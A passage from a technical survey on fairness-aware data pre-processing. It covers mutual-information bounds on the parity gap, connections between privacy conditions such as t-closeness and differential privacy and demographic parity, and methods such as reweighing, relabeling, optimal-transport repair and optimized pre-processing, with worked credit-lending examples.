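This gives a bound of 0.125, compared with a true maximum of 0.1. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, by which each inner sum is at least twice the squared total variation distance between that group's distribution and the pooled one. The pooled distribution lies halfway between the two groups' distributions, so each distance is TV/2. Therefore I ≥ 2 · (TV/2)² = TV²/2, and rearranging gives the bound. With groups of unequal size, the same steps give gap ≤ √(I / (2 · P(S = 0) · P(S = 1))).

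Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) proved a bound of this kind in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*. Researchers had already used mutual information as a stand-in for parity because no processing of Z can add information about S. Gupta and colleagues point out that this fact alone does not show how large the gap can be. Their published bound is twice the one above, or 0.25 in the example, because it uses the full sum of absolute differences instead of half of it.

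McNamara and colleagues had earlier proved a version based on how uncertain S remains once Z is known. It also gives about 0.125 in the example, but it works badly when the groups differ in size. In their Adult data, where 67% of people are men, it would guarantee only 51 points even for a representation that contained no information about sex. The bound from Gupta and colleagues falls to zero as the information about S falls to zero.

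These bounds are loose, so a producer who relies on one has to remove more information than necessary. Luo and colleagues cite a result on Adult from Gupta and colleagues, in which an encoder with about 0.035 nats of information led to an observed gap of about 0.15. To guarantee that gap in advance, the published formula allows only 0.0025 nats, and the tighter one about 0.01. The comparison probably overstates the slack, since a bank that set out to discriminate might have produced a larger gap from the same data. But Luo and colleagues also trained an encoder on Adult with a limit of 0.0044 nats, enough to guarantee a gap of at most 0.2, and the actual gap stayed near zero while predictions were relatively poor. Part of this unnecessary removal came from their estimate of the information, which also counted what Z revealed about X within each group.

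Mutual information remains popular because it is easier to optimize. The best balanced error depends on hard guesses, and a small change to the encoder usually changes none of them, so gradient-based training gets little guidance from it. Madras and colleagues replace the hard guesses with probabilities, but note that the resulting objective can still be difficult to optimize. Mutual information changes smoothly and can be split into parts. If the encoder uses only X and random noise, then:

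I(Z; S) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | S)

Gupta and colleagues limit the information about S without training an adversary by estimating an upper limit for the first term and a lower limit for the second. Luo and colleagues object that the second estimate tends to be too high in practice. When it is, the information about S looks smaller than it is, and the guarantee fails.

Mutual information also protects small groups poorly. It is an average over people, so an encoder can reveal almost completely who belongs to a small group while raising the mutual information only slightly. With more than two groups, the bound from Gupta and colleagues depends on the share of the smallest. If that share is 5%, mutual information of 0.0078 nats gives a limit above 1, which doesn't constrain any classifier. Total variation avoids this problem because it compares each pair of groups directly.

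The averaging also hides the effect of rare values. Adding code D to the example raises the information only from 0.0078 to 0.0104 nats, although it lets the ratio fall to zero. Two 2025 papers on the same design problem differ on this point. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* limits the average, I(Z; S) ≤ ε. *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint* instead limits the chi-squared distance between the group shares at each value of Z and the overall shares. For two groups of equal size, limiting that distance to 1/81 guarantees the four-fifths rule.

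### Equalized odds requires labels

None of these bounds limits differences in error rates. Suppose the bureau sells the three codes to two banks that make different kinds of loan. Each bank has 100 applicants from each group, and 60 of those in group 0 and 40 of those in group 1 would repay.

| | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, all applicants | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Group 1, all applicants | 40 | 30 | 30 |
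| First bank, repayers in group 0 | 42 | 18 | 0 |
| First bank, repayers in group 1 | 28 | 12 | 0 |
| Second bank, repayers in group 0 | 42 | 18 | 0 |
| Second bank, repayers in group 1 | 16 | 12 | 12 |

At the first bank, 70% of repayers in both groups have code A and 30% have code B. Defaulters also have the same mix of codes in both groups (20%, 30% and 50%). Any classifier the bank builds from the codes therefore satisfies equalized odds. At the second bank, the codes predict repayment in group 0 but not in group 1, where 40% of people with each code repay. If this bank approves only code A, it accepts 70% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in group 0, but 40% of each in group 1.

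A bureau without labels sees only the first two rows, which are identical for both banks, so it cannot guarantee equalized odds for either. *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* (2020) likewise states that limiting information about S encourages demographic parity but does not necessarily minimize the equalized odds gap.

With labels, the earlier proof applies separately to repayers (Y = 1) and defaulters (Y = 0). The largest possible difference in true positive rates is the total variation distance between P(Z | S = 0, Y = 1) and P(Z | S = 1, Y = 1). The same distance with Y = 0 is the largest possible difference in false positive rates. At the second bank, these distances are 0.3 and 0.2. Madras and colleagues measure unfairness by adding the two differences, while Luo and colleagues take the larger, so the bank's worst case would be 0.5 under the first measure and 0.3 under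 the second.

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) proves that if both distances are zero, every classifier satisfies equalized odds and its demographic parity gap is at most the difference in base rates. For the first bank, that difference is 20 points, and approving only code A leaves a gap of 10 points. But this guarantee applies to only one set of labels. To offer it to a new lender, a bureau first needs that lender's repayment records and may have to change the encoder.

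### What the guarantee assumes

The equation relating the largest gap to the lowest balanced error is exact only if the producer knows the true distribution of Z in each group. A real bureau has only a sample, so it must allow for sampling error. It also needs the best possible guesser, because a weak one can miss information about group membership that remains in Z, as in the age-and-area example.

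The bank's applicants must also come from the population the bureau measured. If the applicants change over time, or if one bank attracts an unusual mix, the probabilities in the example no longer apply.

Finally, the bank must base its decisions on Z alone. If it also knows its applicants' addresses, it can ignore the bureau's codes and decide by postcode.

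## What the approach takes from privacy-preserving data publishing

Hospitals, statistics offices and companies cleaned data before release long before anyone did so for fairness. They wanted to protect the people in the data while letting analysts work freely with the rest of the information. McNamara and colleagues point out that this kind of pre-processing is common in privacy research, and Zemel and colleagues borrow the field's term "sanitized" to describe a representation. Fair representation learning takes from privacy research the idea that data must meet a condition, whatever an analyst later does with them.

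Privacy researchers hoped that such conditions would remove the need for laborious tests of each dataset. In *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025) find that the main conditions can fall short, either because their definitions have problems or because they require unacceptable trade-offs between privacy and utility.

### Three conditions and the attacks behind them

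Removing names from a file does not make it anonymous. Lecture slides by Navarro-Arribas (2021) cite a finding that date of birth, gender and five-digit ZIP code together single out 87.1% of the US population. Anyone who has these facts from another source can find a person's row and read the rest of it. Netflix released "anonymized" film ratings for a contest, and researchers identified users by matching the ratings with reviews on IMDb. Facts that allow such matching are called quasi-identifiers.

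Suppose a statistics office has a file on 40 people in a town. The only quasi-identifier is the home address, and the secret is each person's ethnic group, S.

| District | People | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far north | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Inner north | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Inner south | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Far south | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The office replaces each address with an area, and it can draw the areas in several ways.

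| Areas in the published file | Group 1's share of each area | Strictest condition met |
|---|---|---|
| Four districts | 100%, 60%, 30%, 10% | k-anonymity (k = 10) |
| North, south | 80%, 20% | l-diversity (l = 2) |
| Outer (far north and far south), inner | 55%, 45% | t-closeness (t = 0.05) |

Under k-anonymity, at least k people must share each combination of quasi-identifiers that appears in the file. With four districts, someone who knows a neighbor's address can't tell which of ten rows is the neighbor's. But if the neighbor lives in the far north, all ten rows show group 1, so that person learns the neighbor's group anyway. This is called a homogeneity attack. *From t-Closeness to Differential Privacy and Vice Versa in Data Anonymization* (Domingo-Ferrer and Soria-Comas, 2015) describes basic k-anonymity as protecting against identity disclosure but not attribute disclosure.

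l-diversity stops this attack by requiring at least l well-represented values of the secret in every cell, meaning every set of people who look identical in the file. The north and the south each contain both groups. However, an attacker who knew only that half the town belongs to group 1 can now put the chance at 80% for anyone in the north. This skewness attack is worse when the secret is rare. If a virus infects 1% of people, a cell in which half are infected has two well-represented values, yet it raises the estimate for everyone in it from 1% to 50%. Values can also differ in name but not much in meaning. A cell with gastritis, a gastric ulcer and stomach cancer is 3-diverse, and it still reveals that everyone in it has a stomach disease.

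Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007), in *t-Closeness*, therefore compare each cell with the whole file. The distribution of the secret in every cell must be within a distance t of its overall distribution. For a secret with two values, this becomes:

|P(S = 1 | z) − p| ≤ t for every z

Here z is the cell and p is group 1's overall share. The outer and inner areas meet this condition with t = 0.05, so an attacker who learns someone's area learns very little about their ethnicity.

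### From t-closeness to the parity gap

If z is everything a bank knows about an applicant, t-closeness for S is nearly a fairness condition. It limits the mix of groups at each z, while demographic parity depends on how each group is spread over the values of z. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(z | S = 1) − P(z | S = 0) = P(z) · [P(S = 1 | z) − p] / [p(1 − p)]

Half the sum of the absolute differences on the left is the total variation distance, which equals the largest parity gap. Each bracket on the right is at most t in size, so:

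largest gap ≤ t / [2p(1 − p)]

With groups of equal size and t = 0.05, the groups' acceptance rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. A bank that lends only to people in the outer area reaches this limit, because it accepts 55% of group 1 and 45% of group 0. For the north and south, t is 0.3 and the limit is 60 points, which a bank reaches by lending only in the south.

The same t gives small groups less protection. If group 1 is 10% of the population and t is 0.05, the limit is 28 points. A bank reaches it if half of all people live in areas where group 1's share is 15%, the other half live in areas where it is 5%, and the bank approves everyone in one half and no one in the other.

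Because t-closeness applies to every cell, however rare, it also limits the ratio of approval rates. For groups of equal size, the earlier condition for the four-fifths rule (a share between 4/9 and 5/9 at every value of Z) is equivalent to t ≤ 1/18, or about 0.056. The outer and inner areas just meet this condition. A small total variation distance does not limit the ratio, as the rare code D showed in the previous section. It keeps P(S = 1 | z) close to p only on average over people, although Zemel and colleagues state that it does so for every code z in their representation.

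*Data Anonymity Meets Non-Discrimination* (Ruggieri, 2013) formally connects privacy to non-discrimination using α-protection, a measure of discrimination in recorded decisions. Roughly, a table is α-protective if no group, in any sufficiently common set of circumstances, is refused at α or more times the rate of a comparison group. The paper proves that t-closeness guarantees α-protection, for a value of α that depends on t and on how one measures discrimination. Algorithms written for privacy can therefore also limit discrimination. The paper adapts one such algorithm, Mondrian, which groups records into cells using several features at once. *Using t-closeness anonymity to control for non-discrimination* (Ruggieri, 2014) adds Sabre, which sorts records into buckets and redistributes them among cells.

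### Choosing what to release by optimization

The office in the example compared three maps by hand. In *Privacy Against Statistical Inference*, Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz (2012) treat choosing a map as an optimization problem. A user wants to send data X to a service, such as a film recommender, without revealing a correlated secret S, so the user sends a distorted version Z. The service is both the legitimate recipient and the adversary. The paper's analysis assumes the worst case, in which the service knows how X and S are related and exactly how the user distorts the data.

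The adversary assigns a probability to each value of S and pays a cost that depends on how good this guess is. The user's loss of privacy is the amount by which the adversary's average cost falls after it sees Z. If the cost is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true value, then:

loss of privacy = H(S) − H(S | Z) = I(Z; S)

The entropy H(S) measures uncertainty about S, and H(S | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. The loss is therefore the mutual information from the previous section. Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz minimize it subject to a limit on the average distortion of X, and they prove that the problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution. In a stricter version, they limit the loss at the most revealing value of Z, so the limit also covers rare codes.

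Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, measure usefulness by mutual information too. Their privacy funnel is:

minimize I(Z; S) subject to I(Z; X) ≥ R

In the town example, X is a person's district and Z is the published area. Both two-area maps keep 0.69 nats of information about where people live, half of what the four districts contain. But the north/south map reveals 0.193 nats about ethnicity, while the outer/inner map reveals only 0.005.

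Makhdoumi and colleagues search for such solutions with a greedy algorithm. It starts with Z = X and repeatedly merges the two values whose merger removes the most information about S, as long as I(Z; X) stays at or above R. With R = 0.69, the algorithm first merges the far north with the far south and then the two inner districts, which produces the third map. The funnel isn't a convex problem, so the algorithm may miss the best solution.

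Makhdoumi and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1994 US census data, releasing versions of age, gender and education while trying to hide age and income. For each amount of information kept, they also searched for the mapping that revealed the most about the secret. They warn that a carelessly designed mapping could reveal any amount between that maximum and the algorithm's result. They prove that for an adversary with any other bounded loss function, the privacy leakage is at most a constant times √I(Z; S), the same square root that appears in the bound on the parity gap.

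Sometimes the leak can be zero. *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) analyzes "perfect privacy", the case in which Z is independent of the secret but still informative about X. The office can achieve it by picking two of the ten far-north residents at random and listing them as "inner", which makes their entries false. Group 1 then makes up half of each area, with 9 of the 18 people in the outer area and 11 of the 22 in the inner area.

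Fair representation learning, including the LFR method of Zemel and colleagues, solves essentially the same problem as privacy-preserving data publishing, with group membership as the secret. Calmon later co-developed optimized pre-processing (2017), a fairness method that also edits data by solving a convex optimization problem.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a condition on the procedure that produces a release. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. A randomized procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set B of possible results:

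Pr(M(D) ∈ B) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ B)

With ε = 0.1, changing one person's record can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely. To publish a count under this condition, a statistics office can add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, for an average error of 10 people.

Individual fairness has the same form as differential privacy, since both require similar inputs to lead to similar distributions over outputs. In differential privacy, the inputs are databases, and two databases are similar if they differ in one row. In individual fairness, the inputs are people, compared by their features, which are the columns of a database. Zemel and colleagues describe this analogy and note that techniques from differential privacy can help achieve individual fairness.

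The resemblance does not extend to hiding S. Suppose the town has a million people, with the same shares as before, so that 400,000 of the 500,000 people in the north belong to group 1. Noise of about 10 people per count barely changes the 80% share, and a bank can still use it to redline. The definition allows this because the pattern would be the same without any one person's record, so a resident who never took part in the survey is just as exposed to the inference.

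Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz prove that, for any ε, a differentially private release can reveal an arbitrarily large amount of information. In their proof, people's records are so strongly correlated that the true count is always a multiple of some number k. If k is 100 and ε is 0.1, rounding the noisy count to the nearest multiple of 100 recovers the true count more than 99% of the time. Real records are rarely so regular, but the proof shows that differential privacy alone does not limit how much a release reveals about S.

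Local differential privacy, in which each person's record gets its own noise before anyone collects it, limits the gap between groups' approval rates. It requires any two people's chances of producing a given Z to differ by a factor of at most e^ε. A group's approval rate is an average of its members' chances, so the ratio between two groups' rates can't fall below e^(−ε). The four-fifths rule holds for every classifier if ε ≤ 0.22. But this much noise also makes reliable and unreliable borrowers look almost the same.

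Experimental results fit this difference. In *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) cite several studies in which local differential privacy improved group fairness. Differentially private training on a central database worsened group fairness in some studies and had more limited effects in others.

A result by Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor explains why differential privacy guarantees so little about S. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius had proposed that access to a database should not let an attacker learn anything about a person that the attacker couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor proved that no useful release can meet this standard against every attacker. For example, if an attacker knows that a man earns $5,000 more than the average in his town, publishing the average reveals his salary to the attacker, even if he isn't in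 the data. The general proof constructs outside knowledge that reveals a secret only when combined with the useful information in the release.

Sanitized data for fair classification have the same weakness, as the age-and-area example showed. The outer and inner areas also look safe, since someone in the outer area has a 55% chance of belonging to group 1. If a bank knows only that a person lives in the north, the chance is 80%. A bank that knows both facts can be certain, because everyone in the far north belongs to group 1. The theorem suggests that a bureau cannot certify useful data against every possible side file, though it does not imply that any particular bank has the missing fact.

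### Where privacy and fairness part

Fairness differs from privacy in that it concerns how others treat a person rather than what they can find out about them. Hajian (2013), in *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining*, observes that many people may not mind others knowing their ethnic origin but would strongly object to being refused credit because of it.

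Data can pass a privacy test and fail a parity test, or the reverse. The map of north and south is 20-anonymous and 2-diverse, but a bank can still use it to approve 80% of one group and 20% of the other. Suppose instead that a bureau pairs each person in group 1 with someone in group 0 who has the same income and debts, and releases those figures exactly. No classifier using them can produce a parity gap, but anyone who knows what a neighbor earns may be able to look up the neighbor's debts. Rare cases also matter more for privacy than for parity, because exposing one person in 10,000 is a breach but hardly changes a gap between group averages.

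Anonymizing a file can increase the discrimination recorded in it. Hajian uses a table of seven credit applicants, in which two of three women and one of four men are refused. To make the file more anonymous, a publisher might replace one person's sex with "any". How this changes the refusal rates depends on whose entry is replaced.

| Person whose sex is hidden | Women refused | Men refused | Ratio |
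|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 2.67 |
| A refused woman | 1 of 2 | 1 of 4 | 2 |
| An approved woman | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 | 4 |
| An approved man | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 |

k-anonymity takes no account of who was refused, so a publisher who checks only for privacy could choose any of these.

Arcolezi and colleagues measured the effect of anonymization on classifiers trained on Adult, COMPAS and ACSIncome. They treated every column except the label as a quasi-identifier, let the software drop up to 20% of records, and averaged the results over 40 runs. On Adult, raising k from 1 (no anonymity) to 100 increased the parity gap between men and women from 0.38 to almost 0.68, and the difference in true positive rates from 0.2 to nearly 0.8. At least two of their three measures of group fairness also got worse on the other datasets.

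Two measures of individual fairness improved, mainly because coarser data give the classifier identical inputs for more people. Arcolezi and colleagues warn against interpreting the improvement as fairer treatment.

t-closeness raised the gaps on Adult about as much as k-anonymity did. This does not contradict Ruggieri's result or the bound above. The secret in these tests appears to have been the label (such as high income), not the group, so t-closeness did not limit what the data revealed about sex. The values of t were also very loose, between 0.45 and 0.55. Even with sex as the secret and equal groups, t = 0.45 would allow a gap of 90 points.

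A publisher who wants both kinds of protection has to check for both. Hajian extended Incognito, a k-anonymity algorithm, to do this. The extended algorithm searches the possible ways of coarsening each column and keeps those that satisfy both k-anonymity and α-protection. On the Adult dataset, its output was as useful as data with k-anonymity alone, or slightly less so. For publishing frequent patterns instead of records, Hajian, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2014) found that k-anonymity gave a better trade-off between protection and data quality than differential privacy.

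The fairness guarantee in Hajian's method is limited, because even when a table passes the discrimination test, a classifier can still treat women worse through other columns that predict sex. In one small example, three coarsened versions of a table are 3-anonymous, and two of them also pass the test. Both replace every entry for sex with "any sex", which amounts to deleting the sex column. They pass because nobody can extract a rule about women from a table that doesn't record sex.

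## Editing the data directly: weights, labels and features

The simplest fairness methods keep a dataset in its original form, so an age column still contains ages, but they give some records more weight than others or change their labels or feature values. Changing weights or labels only influences what a model learns, while changing features can limit every classifier that uses them, but only if the method removes what the features reveal about the sensitive attribute S both individually and in combination.

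### Labels and weights

Suppose a bank's training data cover 50 people in each group. In group 0, 30 people have positive labels, and in group 1 only 10 do, so the gap in positive-label rates is 40 percentage points. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) describe several ways to close such a gap before training.

Relabeling, which they first proposed in 2009, changes M labels in each group:

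M = gap · n₀ · n₁ / n = 0.4 · 50 · 50 / 100 = 10

Ten negative labels in group 1 become positive and ten positive labels in group 0 become negative, so each group has 20 positives. Kamiran and Calders train a model to score everyone and use the scores to choose whose labels to change. They relabel the highest-scoring negatives in group 1 and the lowest-scoring positives in group 0, since changing these borderline cases reduces accuracy the least.

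Reweighing keeps every label but gives each record a weight:

w(s, y) = P(s) · P(y) / P(s, y)

The numerator is how common the combination of group and label would be if the two were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is.

| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, positive | 30 | 0.5 · 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.67 | 20 |
| Group 0, negative | 20 | 0.5 · 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.5 | 30 |
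| Group 1, positive | 10 | 0.5 · 0.4 / 0.1 = 2 | 20 |
| Group 1, negative | 40 | 0.5 · 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.75 | 30 |

Some training algorithms cannot use weights. For these, Kamiran and Calders duplicate and drop records until the four counts match the last column, either at random or starting with borderline cases (preferential sampling).

Whether relabeling is defensible depends on what the labels record. Changing the hiring decisions of biased managers may correct past mistakes, but changing records of who repaid a loan makes the data false. Relabeling also reduces accuracy. Kamiran and Calders prove that, when the groups are the same size and the total number of approvals stays the same, even a perfect predictor must lose half a point of accuracy for each point by which it narrows the gap. Closing the 40-point gap therefore lowers accuracy by 20 points, which matches the 20 labels changed out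 of 100.

On the Adult dataset, a decision tree trained on the original data had a gap of 16.48 points between men and women and an accuracy of 86.05%. Preferential sampling reduced the gap to 3.32 points and the accuracy to 84.3%. With a nearest-neighbor classifier, it reduced the gap from 17.93 points to 0.11. The result depends on which classifier is trained on the data. Kamiran and Calders describe fairer predictions only as "likely".

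These methods cannot guarantee more because they don't change the features, so X reveals S as well as it did before. A malicious bank can ignore the labels and lend by postcode, and an honest bank can end up lending by postcode too. Suppose postcode is the only feature and the 100 people are distributed as follows.

| | South | North |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, positive labels | 30 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
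| Group 1, positive labels | 5 of 10 | 5 of 40 |
| Positive share, original data | 70% | 10% |
| Positive share, after reweighing | 62% | 20% |
| Positive share, after relabeling | 60% | 20% |

With any of the three datasets, the most accurate model approves everyone in the south and nobody in the north. It approves 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, a wider gap than in the original labels.

A practical advantage of these methods is that they change only the training data, so nobody has to transform a new applicant's record or know the applicant's group.

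### Moving each group's values to a common distribution

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, leave the labels unchanged and repair the features by replacing each value with the value at the same rank in a distribution that both groups share. A person's rank is taken within their own group. Suppose three people in group 0 have credit scores of 10, 20 and 30, and three in group 1 have scores of 30, 40 and 50. If the shared distribution is 20, 30 and 40, the lowest scorer in each group gets 20, the middle scorer gets 30 and the highest gets 40.

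| Rank within group | Group 0 | Group 1 | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Middle | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Highest | 30 | 50 | 40 |

As a formula:

repaired x = F_A⁻¹(F_s(x))

F_s(x) is the rank of x within group s, and F_A⁻¹ gives the value at that rank in the common distribution A. At each rank, the value in A is the median of the groups' values, which for two groups is the midpoint. Feldman and colleagues prove that this choice minimizes the sum of the earthmover distances between A and the groups' original distributions. The earthmover distance is the smallest average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into another. Here, the distance between each group's original distribution and A is 10.

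The repaired score contains no information about S, and people keep their order within each group. But an original score of 30 becomes 40 for someone in group 0 and 20 for someone in group 1. The data producer therefore has to know every new applicant's group, and a US lender that used such scores would risk a disparate-treatment claim. Feldman and colleagues compare their method to a Texas rule that admits the top tenth of every high school class to the state university, though that rule ranks students within schools rather than within racial groups.

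The measure of usefulness is one minus the balanced error rate in predicting Y. On the Adult dataset, full repair lowered it only from about 74% to 72%. On German credit, with age as the sensitive attribute, it fell from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing. Both tests left out unordered categories such as occupation, because the method needs values it can rank.

### Partial repair

Since full repair can destroy so much information, Feldman and colleagues also let the producer move each value only part of the way:

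partly repaired x = (1 − λ) · x + λ · (repaired x)

With λ = 0.5, the scores become 15, 25 and 35 in group 0 and 25, 35 and 45 in group 1. The total variation distance, which equals the largest gap any classifier can produce, falls from 67 to 33 points. But with λ = 0.9, the scores are 19, 29 and 39 in group 0 and 21, 31 and 41 in group 1. No score occurs in both groups, so a bank can work out everyone's group from the score alone, and the largest gap rises to 100 points.

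*Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (Gordaliza, del Barrio and colleagues, 2018) explains that partial repair reduces how far values would have to move for the groups to match, while total variation depends on how often the groups have the same values. In large datasets with smooth, overlapping distributions, reducing one often reduces the other, but the partial repair level λ does not by itself guarantee a reduction in total variation.

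Their alternative, random repair, gives each person the fully repaired value with probability λ and the original value otherwise. This limits the largest gap between the groups to (1 − λ) times its original size. With λ = 0.9, the groups differ only in the tenth of cases that keep their original scores, so the largest gap falls from 67 points to about 7. But two applicants from the same group with the same original score can receive different repaired scores by chance.

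### Columns that reveal the group jointly

Feldman and colleagues repair each column separately. In the age-and-area example, each column already has the same distribution in both groups, so the repair leaves the data unchanged, even though the two columns together reveal the group.

Feldman and colleagues would have missed this kind of leak in their experiments. They tested their repaired data with logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and naive Bayes, none of which can detect a pattern that exists only in the combination of two columns.

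Deleting one of the columns is not reliable either. In a simulation in *Repairing without Retraining* (2019), two features together revealed group membership and predicted the label. Removing one of them raised measured discrimination from 14.0% to 24.8%.

In *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017), Johndrow and Lum solve the problem by repairing one column, then repairing the next separately for each value of the first, and so on. In the example, ages stay as they are. The young people in group 1 all live in the north and those in group 0 all live in the south, so the method assigns each young person to the north or south at random, and does the same for the old. Age and area together then contain no information about S, but area is also useless for predicting repayment.

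Each additional column divides the data into smaller subsets, which makes the estimated ranks less reliable. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) describes the chained version but repairs each column separately in its application, even though the columns may still reveal S together.

### Optimal transport

Optimal transport moves whole records at once. Each record is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and both groups move to their barycenter, the distribution ν that minimizes:

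P(S = 0) · W²(μ₀, ν) + P(S = 1) · W²(μ₁, ν)

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the groups' original distributions, and W² is the smallest average squared distance that records must move to turn one distribution into another. For the credit scores, with groups of equal size, the barycenter is again 20, 30 and 40. If group 0 made up three quarters of the population, it would be 15, 25 and 35, so the larger group would move less. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) instead uses the point halfway between the two distributions, so the average squared distance moved is the same for both groups.

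In the age-and-area example, one solution gives everyone the same intermediate age and leaves their areas unchanged. Half of each group lives in each area, so the new records reveal nothing about S. This solution preserves area, which the chained repair scrambled, but removes the differences in age.

Gordaliza and colleagues also bound the loss of accuracy. As *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) summarizes the result, full repair increases the best classifier's error by at most a constant times a measure of how far the two groups' distributions are from the barycenter. Moving both groups to the barycenter minimizes this bound, though another common distribution might reduce accuracy less for a particular task.

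A transport plan calculated from a sample specifies only how to change the records in that sample, so the 2025 paper extends the plan smoothly to new records. Huang, Tang and Chang (2024) note in *AdapFair* that methods based on optimal transport also often require solving a very large linear program or settling for an approximation.

### Optimized pre-processing

Calmon, Wei and colleagues, in *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, edit features and labels together, at random. For every combination of S, X and Y, their mapping specifies the probability of each possible new record (X′, Y′). An optimizer chooses these probabilities to:

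minimize the distance between P(X′, Y′) and P(X, Y)

subject to |P(Y′ = y | S = s) / P(Y′ = y | S = t) − 1| ≤ ε for all labels y and groups s and t

and E[δ | S, X, Y] ≤ c for every combination of S, X and Y

Minimizing the distance keeps the dataset as a whole useful. The limit ε controls how much the new labels can differ between groups. The limit c controls how much each individual's record can be distorted, as measured by δ, a penalty that the producer sets for each kind of change. Without c, the optimizer could replace everyone's record with a random draw from the population. This would preserve the overall statistics and eliminate discrimination, but nobody would be judged on their own record.

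Calmon and colleagues apply the method to COMPAS with ε = 0.1 and c = 0.5 in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017), a longer version of the paper.

| | Labeled as reoffending, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Black women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

A very high penalty for relabeling a non-reoffender as a reoffender led the optimizer to narrow the gap mostly by removing reoffending labels, including about a third of those given to Black men. The optimizer also moved some people under 25 into the 25–45 age band. The limits can conflict. With c = 0.25, no solution existed once ε fell to about 0.2.

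When Calmon and colleagues trained logistic regression and random forests on the edited data, discrimination on COMPAS and Adult fell close to the target. On COMPAS, their method lost more accuracy than LFR. On Adult, LFR with its recommended settings reduced discrimination only slightly. Calmon and colleagues do not claim that their method is better, because the results depend on the settings of both methods.

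The limit ε applies to the new labels Y′, but the new features X′ can still reveal S. Calmon and colleagues can therefore extend the guarantee only to models that closely reproduce the pattern of the new labels and are allowed to use S. If the law requires the producer to withhold S, the guarantee generally fails. An extra condition can restore it but makes the optimization problem non-convex.

The method also becomes impractical as the number of features grows. The COMPAS version has 18 combinations of age band, charge level and number of prior crimes. With two labels and four groups, there are 144 kinds of person, each with 36 possible new records, which makes 5,184 probabilities to choose. Ten features with five values each, two labels and two groups would require more than 700 trillion. Most combinations would also be missing from the training data, so there would be no data for estimating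 their frequency. Calmon and colleagues suggest reducing the number of combinations first, for example by clustering. For Adult, they used only age in decades and years of education as features.

### Cleaning data for a known task

Full repair makes entire records independent of S, although demographic parity requires this only of a bank's decisions. Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, argue that this stricter condition sacrifices more accuracy than necessary. Their argument uses the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi correlation ρ, which is the strongest correlation between any function of one variable and any function of another. For every function u of the cleaned features X′:

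ρ(u(X′), S) ≤ ρ(X′, S)

A model's predictions can be fair even when its features are not. Suppose that 40% of group 0 are high earners and another 20% have held the same job for many years, while in group 1 these shares are reversed. If both kinds of people repay, a bank can lend to all of them and approve 60% of each group. Full repair still has to change these records. Recording some high earners as long-serving employees instead would not change the bank's decisions, but recording them as having neither advantage would make it reject people who would repay. A data producer who doesn't know the task can't tell which changes are harmless.

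Sohn and colleagues train the editing function together with a simulated user, whose model learns to predict the edited labels as accurately as possible. The editing function then adjusts the data, within set limits on how much features and labels may change, so that this model's predictions stay accurate but correlate less with the sensitive attribute S.

In tests on Adult, ACSEmployment and ACSPublicCoverage with five kinds of downstream model, the method generally balanced fairness and accuracy slightly better than four alternatives. One of these, reweighing, did well with boosted trees. The inequality above proves that full repair is stricter, but it doesn't show how much accuracy full repair loses. The practical evidence for the method is therefore limited to these modest differences and a small simulation comparing it with the methods of Feldman and Gordaliza.

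On ACSPublicCoverage, allowing the method to edit labels raised a neural network's AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks positives above negatives) from 0.715 to 0.804. The higher figure measures how well the network predicted the edited labels, so it does not show that the network became better at predicting people's actual insurance status.

Sohn and colleagues also prove bounds on how much fairer later models become. These bounds assume that users train for accuracy, that the simulated user's model is flexible enough to include theirs, and that small changes in the input change the output only a limited amount. Tree-based models may violate the last assumption. The bounds don't cover a malicious bank, since the edited features may still reveal S. The producer must also have the labels and use S to transform each new applicant's record.

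AdapFair adjusts the inputs for one existing classifier, so the classifier doesn't need retraining. Huang and colleagues argue that methods that ignore the classifier change the data too much and lose accuracy unpredictably. But edits designed for one fixed model may not help another. Sohn and colleagues tested this on face photographs using FAAP, an earlier method of this kind. When they trained a smaller network on FAAP's edited images, its error rates remained about as unequal between men and women as before. Images edited with Sohn and colleagues' own method reduced the same measure of inequality from 0.34 to about 0.11.

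### Synthetic data, and what each method limits

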